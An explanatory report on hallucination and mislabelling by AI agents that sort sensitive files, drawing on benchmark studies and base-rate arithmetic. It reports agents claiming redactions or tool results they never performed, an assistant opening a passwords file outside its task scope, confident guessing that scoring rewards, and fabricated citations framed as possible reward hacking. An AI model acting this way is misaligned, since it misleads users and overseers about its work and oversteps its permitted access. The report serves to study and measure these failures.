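# Hallucination and mislabelled data in AI agents that do security-relevant work

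## What it means for an agent to hallucinate about a file

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses again. Organisations now give such agents access to folders, mailboxes and server logs. Some of the material in them, such as passwords, health records and safety settings, is sensitive, meaning that its exposure, loss or alteration would cause harm. An agent has to decide what each file holds, and it sometimes makes mistakes, such as calling a secret harmless, calling a harmless file secret, or reporting something that the file does not contain. Researchers often call all of these errors "hallucination", although they arise in different ways and different checks catch them.

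### One folder, four errors

Suppose a developer asks an agent to publish a project folder of 200 files on a public code-sharing site, and to hold back or redact anything sensitive. The model cannot access the disk directly, so it writes a tool call, which is a request that names outside software and the inputs to give it. The surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The first tool call lists the folder. The next few dozen open some of the files, and the model writes a few lines of reasoning after each. The agent then sorts the files into safe and unsafe, uploads the safe ones and sends the developer a summary.

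A run's trajectory is its full record, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 693 trajectories, represents each step as a thought, an action and an observation. This notation is useful because only the observation comes from outside the model.

Suppose an agent opens `config.yaml`, which contains the live password to the company's database, and labels the file safe. The label is wrong even though the model had just read the password.

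The agent never opens `test_data.csv`. It infers from the name alone that the file holds made-up rows, but the file holds the records of real patients. File names do influence what agents do. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an audit of what agents acquire while they work, describes an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4 that was asked to email a colleague a project update. Only the user's mailbox was in scope, but the assistant also opened a file called `private_server_information_and_passwords.json`. The study attributes this to the file's name alone, which, unlike `test_data.csv`, was accurate.

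The summary also reports an access key on line 212 of `server.log` and gives this as the reason for withholding the log. The log has only 90 lines, and none of them contains an access key.

Last, the agent claims in its summary that it removed client names from `meeting_notes.txt`. No tool call in the trajectory edits that file, and it goes out with the names in it. This is a claim-action mismatch, in which an agent says it did or saw something that its tool calls do not show. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model and largely because of how the test software handled its output.

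A short program could catch three of the four mistakes. It could search the log for the key, look for an edit to the meeting notes, and flag any file that the agent labelled but never read. The mistake about `config.yaml` is harder to catch because the trajectory would look the same if the agent had been right, so someone has to know that the password is live.

### From sentences to actions

The word "hallucination" is older than AI agents. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summarisation, it came to mean anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As language models grew more capable, the word spread to factual errors. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues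 (2025), gives the usual names for the two kinds: a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input, and a factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts. Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly the same split, but they disagree on whether "extrinsic" means anything the source cannot confirm, true or not, or a conflict with outside facts.

A claim about a file can meet one of these two standards and fail the other. Suppose the folder contains a note that the key in `deploy.sh` was revoked last year. An agent that reports the key as revoked is faithful to what it read. If the key was never revoked, the report is false, and publishing the script gives strangers a working credential. In that case, an agent that calls the key live without evidence contradicts its input but happens to be right.

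Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluator cannot say which of these is a hallucination without first fixing a reference world that settles what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. The choice of reference world matters for security work because a benchmark that treats the folder's own text as the truth will pass the agent that published the live key.

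A click or an upload does not state a fact that could be looked up. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, a test of hallucination in agents, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore judge an action by whether it is faithful to the task instructions, the history of the agent's own steps, and its current observations of the environment. Uploading a subfolder that the developer told the agent to leave out violates the instructions. Repeating a redaction that already succeeded ignores the history. Acting on a misread directory listing is unfaithful to the observations.

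In their main example, an agent in a simulated company has to notify two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about invalid passwords. It writes to Mike, then tries to switch to its conversation with Mark, but the switch fails and the screen still shows Mike's conversation. The agent proceeds as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. An agent hallucinates when it clicks a button that does not exist, but not when it goes to the wrong page because it does not know the software.

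To measure this, the team ran agents on simulated office, web and programming tasks, paused each run just before a point where hallucination was likely, and had each model choose the next action. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's run, classified each choice as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. Most models hallucinated at more than 30% of these points. The rate was 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.9% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. It also varied widely by situation. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of cases where the user's goal was impossible to reach, and in none where the only problem was a pop-up.

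These numbers describe older models at moments chosen because they were likely to cause mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary run goes wrong. The judge is also a weak point, since it agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample of 160.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures from a setting closer to the folder example. One part of the benchmark asks models 529 questions about records of an agent working in a live Linux system, such as whether a file exists or whether a command succeeded. Fixed rules, rather than a judge model, score the answers. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.9% of the questions whose answer appeared directly in the visible text. When the record did not contain enough information to answer, GPT-5.5 was wrong 23.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 39.4% of the time. The benchmark kept only questions rated as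 hard, which probably raises all of these rates. The best models can now read a value off the screen with few errors, but an unopened `test_data.csv` is a case where the right answer is "cannot determine".

Lin and colleagues classify agent hallucinations by where in the loop they occur. In their model the agent keeps a belief state, a working picture of its environment. It forms a plan from that picture and the goal, turns the plan into an action, perceives the result, stores it in memory and updates the picture. Agents that work in groups also exchange messages. Five types follow, illustrated here with the folder:

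- Reasoning: the plan looks plausible but has a logical flaw or no support. The agent decides that only files with "password" in the name need checking.
- Execution: the agent claims to have completed a step that it did not perform, or invents a tool or its inputs. The redaction of `meeting_notes.txt` belongs here.
- Perception: the agent's internal version of what it received differs from what was there, for instance when it misreads a scanned page.
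- Memorisation: the agent relies on a stored note that is out of date or false, such as a record that it cleared this folder last week, before someone added the patient data.
- Communication: one agent tells another that the folder is clean when no agent has checked it.

The scheme helps an engineer decide which part of a system to repair. It is less useful for deciding whether something is a hallucination, because the survey's definition includes any "fictitious or erroneous operations" driven by overconfidence. An outside observer also cannot always tell which category an error belongs to. The agent that labelled `config.yaml` "safe" with no explanation may have lost track of the password or may have taken it for a placeholder.

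*AgentHallu* uses a different set of five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use) and traces each error to the earliest step whose correction would have fixed the final answer. Its trained annotators at first agreed on that step in 77.9% of cases, and the best of the 13 models tested found it in 41.1%. These figures are a reason for some caution about any breakdown of agent errors by cause, particularly one produced by a model.

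### Which wrong labels count

An agent can misclassify a file without hallucinating. For example, it can quote the password line from `config.yaml` correctly and wrongly explain that the value looks like a dummy, without inventing anything. Liu and colleagues write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They reserve the word for a false picture of the world, which they separate from bad planning and from training that rewards confident guesses. Even under their definition, whether a wrong label counts can depend on its wording. "This file contains no live credentials" is a false claim about the world and so counts, while "This file is fine to publish" may express a poor judgement about facts that the agent has right.

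In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead define hallucination as confident incorrectness. They treat answers that admit doubt separately, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so.

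Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors by asking the model the same question in about ten equivalent wordings. If any wording brings out the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If none does, and the model never signals doubt, the knowledge is probably missing or out of reach. They built the test for factual questions, but one could also apply it to a file label. On their definition, a confident "safe" for `config.yaml` is a hallucination, whatever the reasoning behind it. By contrast, *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, focuses on a claim's support rather than the model's confidence, because a model may hedge a claim that has support and assert one that has none.

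Security papers fall on both sides. Two of them count only invented evidence:

- *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), on rules for detecting network intrusions, counts a rule as hallucinated if it contains an internet address that the model's input did not supply, or points to a software vulnerability with no link to that input.
- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), on finding traces of attackers in disguised code, counts an address that the model reports and the code does not contain.

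Other papers count wrong verdicts as hallucinations. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) uses the term when a model calls harmless code malicious, and attributes the error to models reacting to keywords. For example, a model labels a script that downloads a safe program as malware delivery because the script contains a network command. In *BEACON*, a system that tags crime victims' accounts with the tactics used against them, Sachdeva, Saravanan and colleagues (2025) count every predicted tag that is missing from the correct labels as a hallucination.

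Misreading a file and misjudging it need different remedies. Comparing an agent's quotations with the file exposes invented content but does not catch a wrong verdict on an accurate quotation. There is still a case for calling both errors hallucination, because the owner of a leaked password does not care which one occurred, and the trajectory often does not show which it was. *LAAF* gives no pooled frequency for hallucination, because the studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and domains.

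In this report, hallucination means a statement or action that the model treats as grounded but that its input or the world does not support. Mislabelling means assigning a file, record or finding to the wrong class, whatever the cause. Many errors are both. This report covers both and notes with each figure which one the study measured.

### Counting the errors

Mislabelling is easier to count than hallucination, because it only requires comparing the agent's labels with the correct ones, called the ground truth. For example, a security officer could read all 200 files in the folder, label each one, and compare those labels with the agent's.

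| | Truly sensitive | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent labels it sensitive | 16 | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Agent labels it harmless | 4 (false negatives) | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A false positive is a harmless item labelled sensitive or dangerous. A false negative is a sensitive or dangerous item that the agent labels harmless or misses. Recall is the share of truly sensitive items that the agent finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of items labelled sensitive that truly are, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all items that are truly sensitive, here 20 of 200, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 94%, which is less impressive than it sounds because an agent that labelled every item harmless would score 90%.

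All of this depends on the ground truth, which can be wrong. Gurram audited the stored answers of one agent benchmark and found that the supposedly correct sequence of tool calls contradicted the task in 360 of 945 cases. The study of Python packages also found dataset errors in cases where the model was right.

The same table also gives very different hallucination rates, depending on the formula. Sachdeva and colleagues divide false positives by everything labelled positive, which is one minus precision and gives 33% here. The study of disguised code divides false positives by the total number of queries, which gives 4% with one query per file. Neither formula counts the agent's four missed files as errors, although they were sensitive and it published them. An agent that labelled all 200 files harmless would publish all 20 sensitive ones and still score zero on the second measure.

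## Why models give confident wrong labels, and what an error rate does at scale

An agent that cannot tell whether the password in `config.yaml` is live could say so and ask the developer, but models often give a definite answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. It argues that pretraining, in which a developer fits the model to a very large body of text, makes some false statements statistically unavoidable. It also argues that post-training, in which the developer adjusts the model with examples and rewards so that it answers usefully, fails to remove them because developers optimise for tests that reward guessing.

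### Errors left by pretraining

A model trained only on true text can still produce false text. To show why, Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Producing one is harder in the sense that a model that reliably does so must already, in effect, separate valid statements from invalid ones.

They divide all plausible responses into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The model gives each response a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it puts on E. The same model can serve as a classifier if one counts a response as "valid" whenever its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test for this classifier is an even mix of valid responses from the training distribution and errors picked at random. The two rates are then related as follows:

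error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the even mix. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model but makes up half of 1/|E| of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. Valid responses that the classifier wrongly rejects all have low probability under the model. A model that matches its training text gives low-probability responses about the same total probability as they have in real text. Valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors make up the rest. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from this match. It is usually small after pretraining, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would have fitted the text better.

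A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. A model with negligible δ that misjudged 20% of birthday statements would get at least 39% wrong when producing them. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times.

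The main inequality gives no useful lower bound on errors when the only options are "sensitive" and "harmless". With one right label and one wrong one, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the misclassification rate cannot go much above one half, so the bound falls to zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives a separate theorem for forced choices. With C options and no way to abstain, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the model's parameters could reach. With two labels the multiplier is 1, so the model's error rate cannot be lower than that misclassification rate. The theorem does not give an error rate for labelling files or determine whether the errors will be leaks or false alarms.

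### Scoring that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, or say "I don't know" or the equivalent. Most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero.

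Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could rank below a fair answer containing hallucinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four other well-known tests. It also links hallucinated tool use to reinforcement learning on one of them, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, because the reward was zero for any response without a matching number.

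On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

They propose stating a penalty in the question. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero,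 so they would have done better by never answering. An organisation could give a file-labelling agent a similar instruction, with the penalty set by how much harm a leak or a wrongly withheld file would do.

### Objections and tests

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns of text, with no contact with the world and no internal record of what it does and does not know. They conclude that changing the reward can alter the style of an answer but not the need to produce one. Their evidence is their own earlier work on a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers.

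That result shows that an outside check can work, but it does not rule out training. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions without any oracle. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues more generally that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger for information that the model never had. For example, a training reward cannot give an agent the current status of a password, and can only make the agent more likely to abstain when it lacks that information.

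Their claim that models have no internal sign of ignorance also conflicts with measurements. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the likeliest opening of an answer with its score for the likeliest opening of an "I don't know". The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average accuracy measure of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

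Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those in earlier layers raise the chance that the model answers, and those in later layers lower it, often by too little. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own scores did. The models were small and answered reading and knowledge questions, so it is still a guess that the same mechanism operates in a large agent reading files.

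It is harder to establish whether rewards cause the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered predictions in advance and put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in pretrained ones. Both results fit the incentive account, but one prediction failed. If models fabricate because training rewards it, the rise should have been steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Models that had simply learned to follow the instruction "give citations" could produce the same figures. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

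*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for answering "I don't know" to questions with checkable answers. Moderate credit cut the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So rewards can reduce guessing. This makes it more plausible that models guess because they are rewarded for it, but it does not show that existing rewards created the problem. Either way, the practical advice is to give the agent a way to say that it cannot tell, and to check the labels it does give against something outside the model.

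### How often current models guess

The most current figures on abstention come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering and other fields, and models answer them without documents or web search.

Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of none when it lacks the right one. A model that is right on 90 questions out of 100, wrong on 8 and silent on 2 has a rate of 80%, even though it answered only 8% of all the questions wrongly.

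The lowest hallucination rates in the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46. Since the net score is effectively the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of questions, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. For a job where wrong answers do damage and asking a human takes little effort, Carbon's record is better, despite its lower accuracy.

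Models have improved quickly on this measure. When the benchmark first appeared, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. Rates varied widely between models. A personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), relayed June rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The question set has since changed, so old and new rates are not strictly comparable. Incentives may also be shifting, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's gain on the company's overall intelligence index to fewer hallucinations.

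A model can also decline to answer too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. An agent that sent half of a company's files to a human for review would save little work.

None of these rates carries over directly to files, because an agent labelling a file usually has the text in front of it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a closer comparison, HalluHard, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and programming. On its research questions, web search cut the share of faulty references from Claude Opus 4.5 from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%. Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, but a model that finds a real source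 can still misreport it, which matters to anyone who relies on an agent's account of a file.

### Causes particular to files

Some causes of wrong labels have less to do with training than with what the agent can see and which answers it is allowed to give. Experiments directly support some of these causes, though usually on tasks other than file labelling.

The best-supported explanation for confident wrong labels is a label set with no "unsure" option. Many systems require one of two values, such as "sensitive" or "harmless", so that other software can act on the result. Kalai and colleagues tested something close to this when they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should make its best guess. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, while its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Roughly nine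 in ten of the questions it stopped declining became errors. That proportion would be lower with two labels, where a blind guess is right half the time, but the output would still not show that the model was unsure. A label set can also lack the right category, for example when a document is confidential only until a merger is announced. Which label a model tends to pick in that case is conjecture.

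There is also good evidence that missing text causes confident wrong labels. File-reading tools often return only the first part of a long file to save space in the model's input. If a log has 5,000 lines and the tool returns the first 500, a password on line 3,000 never reaches the model, and the only sound label is "cannot determine". The HalluWorld results showed that current models often fail to give that answer. The agent may also have no indication that the file continues unless the tool reports the cut.

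A passage in the model's input can also have too little effect on its output. Lin and colleagues list 18 causes of agent hallucination, one of which is that agents given very long instructions may rely on the most recent text and lose track of what came earlier. If the same applies to files, which is an extrapolation from their claim, an instruction at the start of a job to treat everything from the payroll team as confidential might have less effect by the two-hundredth file.

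Agents may plausibly label files by name or format, but the evidence for this is thinner. The assistant that opened a file because its name mentioned passwords shows that names affect which files an agent reads. In the study of Python packages, the researchers attributed false alarms to suspicious keywords, but that was their interpretation of the errors. To show that names decide labels, an experimenter would have to change only the files' names and count how many labels changed. Without such a test, the claim that agents clear `test_data.csv` because of the word "test" is only a reasonable conjecture. The effect of a name is also hard to separate from the effect of missing text, because an agent that sees only part of a file has more reason to rely on its name.

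Even a careful human reader can't always tell a placeholder from a real password. The line `password: changeme` may be a dummy value in a template, or it may be a live password that nobody changed. The text is identical in both cases, so the right label depends on facts outside the file. A randomly generated key is harder still, because whether it works follows no pattern that a model could learn from general training. Models may lean towards "placeholder" because public code contains so many dummy values, and then do the same in private folders, where more of the values are real. Kalai and colleagues describe the general problem, called distribution shift, in which a model is given inputs unlike those it was trained on, but its role in mistakes about passwords is conjecture.

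Finally, a file may have no correct label until someone says who will receive it. A salary table is harmless in an email to the payroll department and damaging in a public folder. Kalai and colleagues set aside such cases as "latent context", where nobody can judge an answer from the question and response alone, such as when someone asks about phones but means land lines. Sensitivity clearly depends on the recipient, but it is unknown how many real labelling errors result from this, and the count would depend on whether the ground-truth labels specify a recipient. Reading more will not help the agent here, but it could ask the user who the file is for, as Lin and colleagues recommend that agents ask when a goal is incomplete.

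### From error rates to false alarms

If an agent's error rates are fixed, the share of its "sensitive" labels that are correct depends heavily on how many of the files are sensitive.

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall, and *f* the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless files that the agent labels sensitive. Out of *N* files, *Nb* are sensitive and the agent correctly flags *Nbr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and it wrongly flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels:

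precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose an agent with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks 10,000 files, 1% of which are sensitive. It finds 90 of the 100 sensitive files and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless files, so 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The table shows the same agent on folders with other base rates.

| Sensitive files in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Precision |
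|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 500 | 95% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 100 | 67% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | about 500 | 1 | 2% |

The top row shows why a good benchmark score can mislead. Test sets often contain about as many sensitive items as harmless ones, because that makes efficient use of labelling effort. If an agent with 95% precision on such a set were run on a company drive where one file in a hundred is sensitive, 85% of its flags would be wrong, even with the same accuracy on each type of file.

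Equivalently, the odds that a flagged file is truly sensitive equal the odds before labelling multiplied by *r*/*f*. With *r*/*f* at 18 and starting odds of 1 to 99, the result is 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%. Perfect recall would raise *r*/*f* only to 20 and precision to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to 65%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. In the 1% case the agent is 95% accurate, while calling every file harmless would be 99% accurate. The "harmless" labels also look reliable as a group, since only 10 of the 9,415 files labelled harmless are sensitive. The danger is that an agent with permission to publish could release those 10.

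The rates in this example are assumptions, and measured rates vary widely between models and tasks. The false positive rate probably also varies between folders. A folder of software tests full of dummy passwords would produce more false alarms than a folder of holiday photographs, even if neither contained a secret. To measure its own precision, an organisation has to label a random sample of its files, and if only 1% are sensitive, the sample must be large to include enough of them.

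### Errors over many steps

An agent's job usually involves many steps, so a small error rate at each step adds up. If each step has a 1% chance of error, independent of the others, a 50-step run has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of having no errors, and a 100-step run has about a 37% chance. Cutting the error rate per step to 0.1% raises the chance for a 50-step run to about 95%.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that they are equally hard, and that one mistake makes the whole run fail. Lin and colleagues argue that agent errors instead propagate, because a misread result affects the agent's later plans. The password sent to the wrong colleague was an error of this kind.

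The effect of error propagation on the 60% figure depends on what "99% per step" means. If it is the chance that a step succeeds when every earlier step has succeeded, the 60% holds however badly things go after the first mistake. If it is an average over all steps in all runs, the share of error-free runs could be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if the errors all fall in the same few runs. Propagation tends to concentrate errors in fewer runs, so more runs are error-free than the simple calculation predicts, but the rest fail much more severely.

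A run can succeed despite a failed step, because agents often recover, for instance by trying again when a command returns an error message. Recovery is less likely after a wrong "harmless" label, which produces no error message. Later steps may also be harder, because the record of the run grows and the agent has more to keep track of. If the error rate per step climbed steadily from 1% to 3% over the 50 steps, the chance of a clean run would fall to about 36%.

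Clustering matters for file labels too. In the example with 100 sensitive files and 90% recall, the agent would miss around 10 files in nearly every run if its errors were independent. Now suppose it catches every sensitive file in nine runs out of ten, but in the other run it decides the whole folder is test data, clears everything and leaks all 100 files. Its average recall is still 90%, but a reviewer who checked a few good runs would see no sign of trouble.

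The same dependence weakens repeated checking. If two readings each miss 10% of sensitive files independently, both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same files for the same reason, the second reading adds nothing. Kalai and colleagues tested a similar check on SimpleQA, in which the model answered twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Their published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 30% to 20%. Among the answers that passed the check, about a quarter of GPT-5's and more than a third of Claude's were still wrong. Some of these may have passed because the model misjudged whether its answers agreed, but many are probably the same mistake made twice. A second reading by the same model therefore helps less than the multiplication suggests, and a check that uses different information, such as testing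 whether the password still works on the database, helps more.

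## Benchmark tests of labelling documents and files as sensitive

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests of models as file labellers. Dobrovolskyi developed TorchSight, an open-source program that scans a folder and labels each document with a language model running on the user's own computer. He compared that model with four commercial models, the same model before fine-tuning, and a set of text-search patterns.

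### TorchSight

TorchSight sorts documents into seven categories: credentials, personal information, financial, medical, confidential, malicious and safe. These divide into 51 subcategories. A document in the credentials category, for example, might hold a password, a private key or a database address containing a login. "Malicious" covers attack code and phishing emails, which are dangerous rather than sensitive. Each document gets a single label, and if it contains several kinds of material, the most severe kind determines the label.

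The program's model, Beam, is a version of Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Dobrovolskyi trained it further on 78,358 labelled examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4. Some examples were deliberately misleading, such as safe documents that look dangerous.

He then tested all the models on 1,000 synthetic documents, 250 of them safe. He also tested most of the models on 500 documents from public collections, which included Enron's corporate emails, medical transcriptions and descriptions of software flaws. Every model received the same instructions and at most the first 6,000 characters of each document.

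| Model | Right category (1,000 synthetic) | Right subcategory | Safe documents labelled as something else | Right category (500 external) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (tuned) | 95.0% | 48.2% | 2.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (untuned) | 86.3% | 19.0% | not given | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.5% | 22.4% | not given |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 11.6% | 48.8% | 65.8% |
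| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 21.0% | 63.2% | 82.0% |
| 48 search patterns | 52.7% | none | 12.8% | not given |

The largest part of Beam's lead comes from safe documents. The commercial models recognised 99.3% to 100% of the documents with credentials, and Beam recognised 96.0%, but the commercial models labelled 22% to 63% of the safe documents as worse than safe. Dobrovolskyi suggests that prompted models can mistake harmless technical text for evidence of a real leak. If 1% of documents were sensitive, only about 4% of Claude Opus 4's flags would be correct even if it caught every sensitive one, compared with about a third of Beam's.

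Beam did worst on medical documents, with a recall of 68%. It labelled 22 of the 100 as personal information and 10 as confidential. An agent that withholds all three kinds would still have withheld every one of them, but the errors would matter more to a hospital that has to apply health-privacy law to some records and not to others. The published precision and recall for the other categories imply that Beam labelled seven of the 750 non-safe documents as safe, all of them malicious, and none of the 600 with credentials, personal, financial, medical or confidential content.

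The extra training helped most with the subcategories. Before that training, the model picked the right category for 86.3% of documents but the right subcategory for only 19.0%, often because it used a label that was not on the list. GPT-5 also used unlisted subcategories, such as `medical.deidentified`. Unlisted labels cause problems for software that acts on them, because a rule written for the 51 known values will not match a new one. Even after training, Beam chose the wrong subcategory more than half the time.

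The untuned Qwen model also beat all four commercial models on the synthetic documents, so their lack of fine-tuning can't fully explain their lower scores. The instructions may have suited Qwen better, or the commercial models may have been more likely to flag documents as sensitive. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the TorchSight scores depend on

Dobrovolskyi tested his own system, Beam, on synthetic documents he had created, after training it largely on synthetic data he had also produced. He checked for exact duplicates between the two sets, but acknowledges that documents from the same author can share habits of wording and layout that make them easier to classify. He also acknowledges that the comparison favours Beam because it had trained with the same instructions used in the test, while the other models saw them for the first time. Worked examples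 or instructions written for each model might have narrowed the gap.

The external documents are only partly reassuring, because five of the six collections they came from are also among Beam's training sources. On the one exception, a set of 100 medical transcriptions, Beam scored 82%, while Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and the untuned Qwen model scored 100%. Beam labelled the other 18 transcriptions as personal information, the same confusion as before.

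The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless files are in the test. The safe documents in the external set were 80 cybersecurity publications from the US government. Claude Sonnet 4 mislabelled 7.5% of them as sensitive, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.8% and GPT-5 11.2%. For the synthetic safe documents, many of which were presumably written to be deceptive, the rates were 33%, 63% and 49% respectively. The harmless files on an ordinary company drive could resemble either set.

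*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) found that the ranking of secret scanners, which search code for the typical formats of keys and passwords, can reverse between synthetic and real material. The scanner with the worst precision on constructed examples raised the fewest alarms on 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, about 0.03 per thousand lines compared with 0.2 for two other well-known scanners. All ten of its alarms were false, and six of them came from a template for a database address with placeholders for the username and password.

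The limit of 6,000 characters is about a thousand words of English, so the scores measure how well the models label the openings of documents. Because every model had the same limit, the test can't measure how often the models would miss a secret further down.

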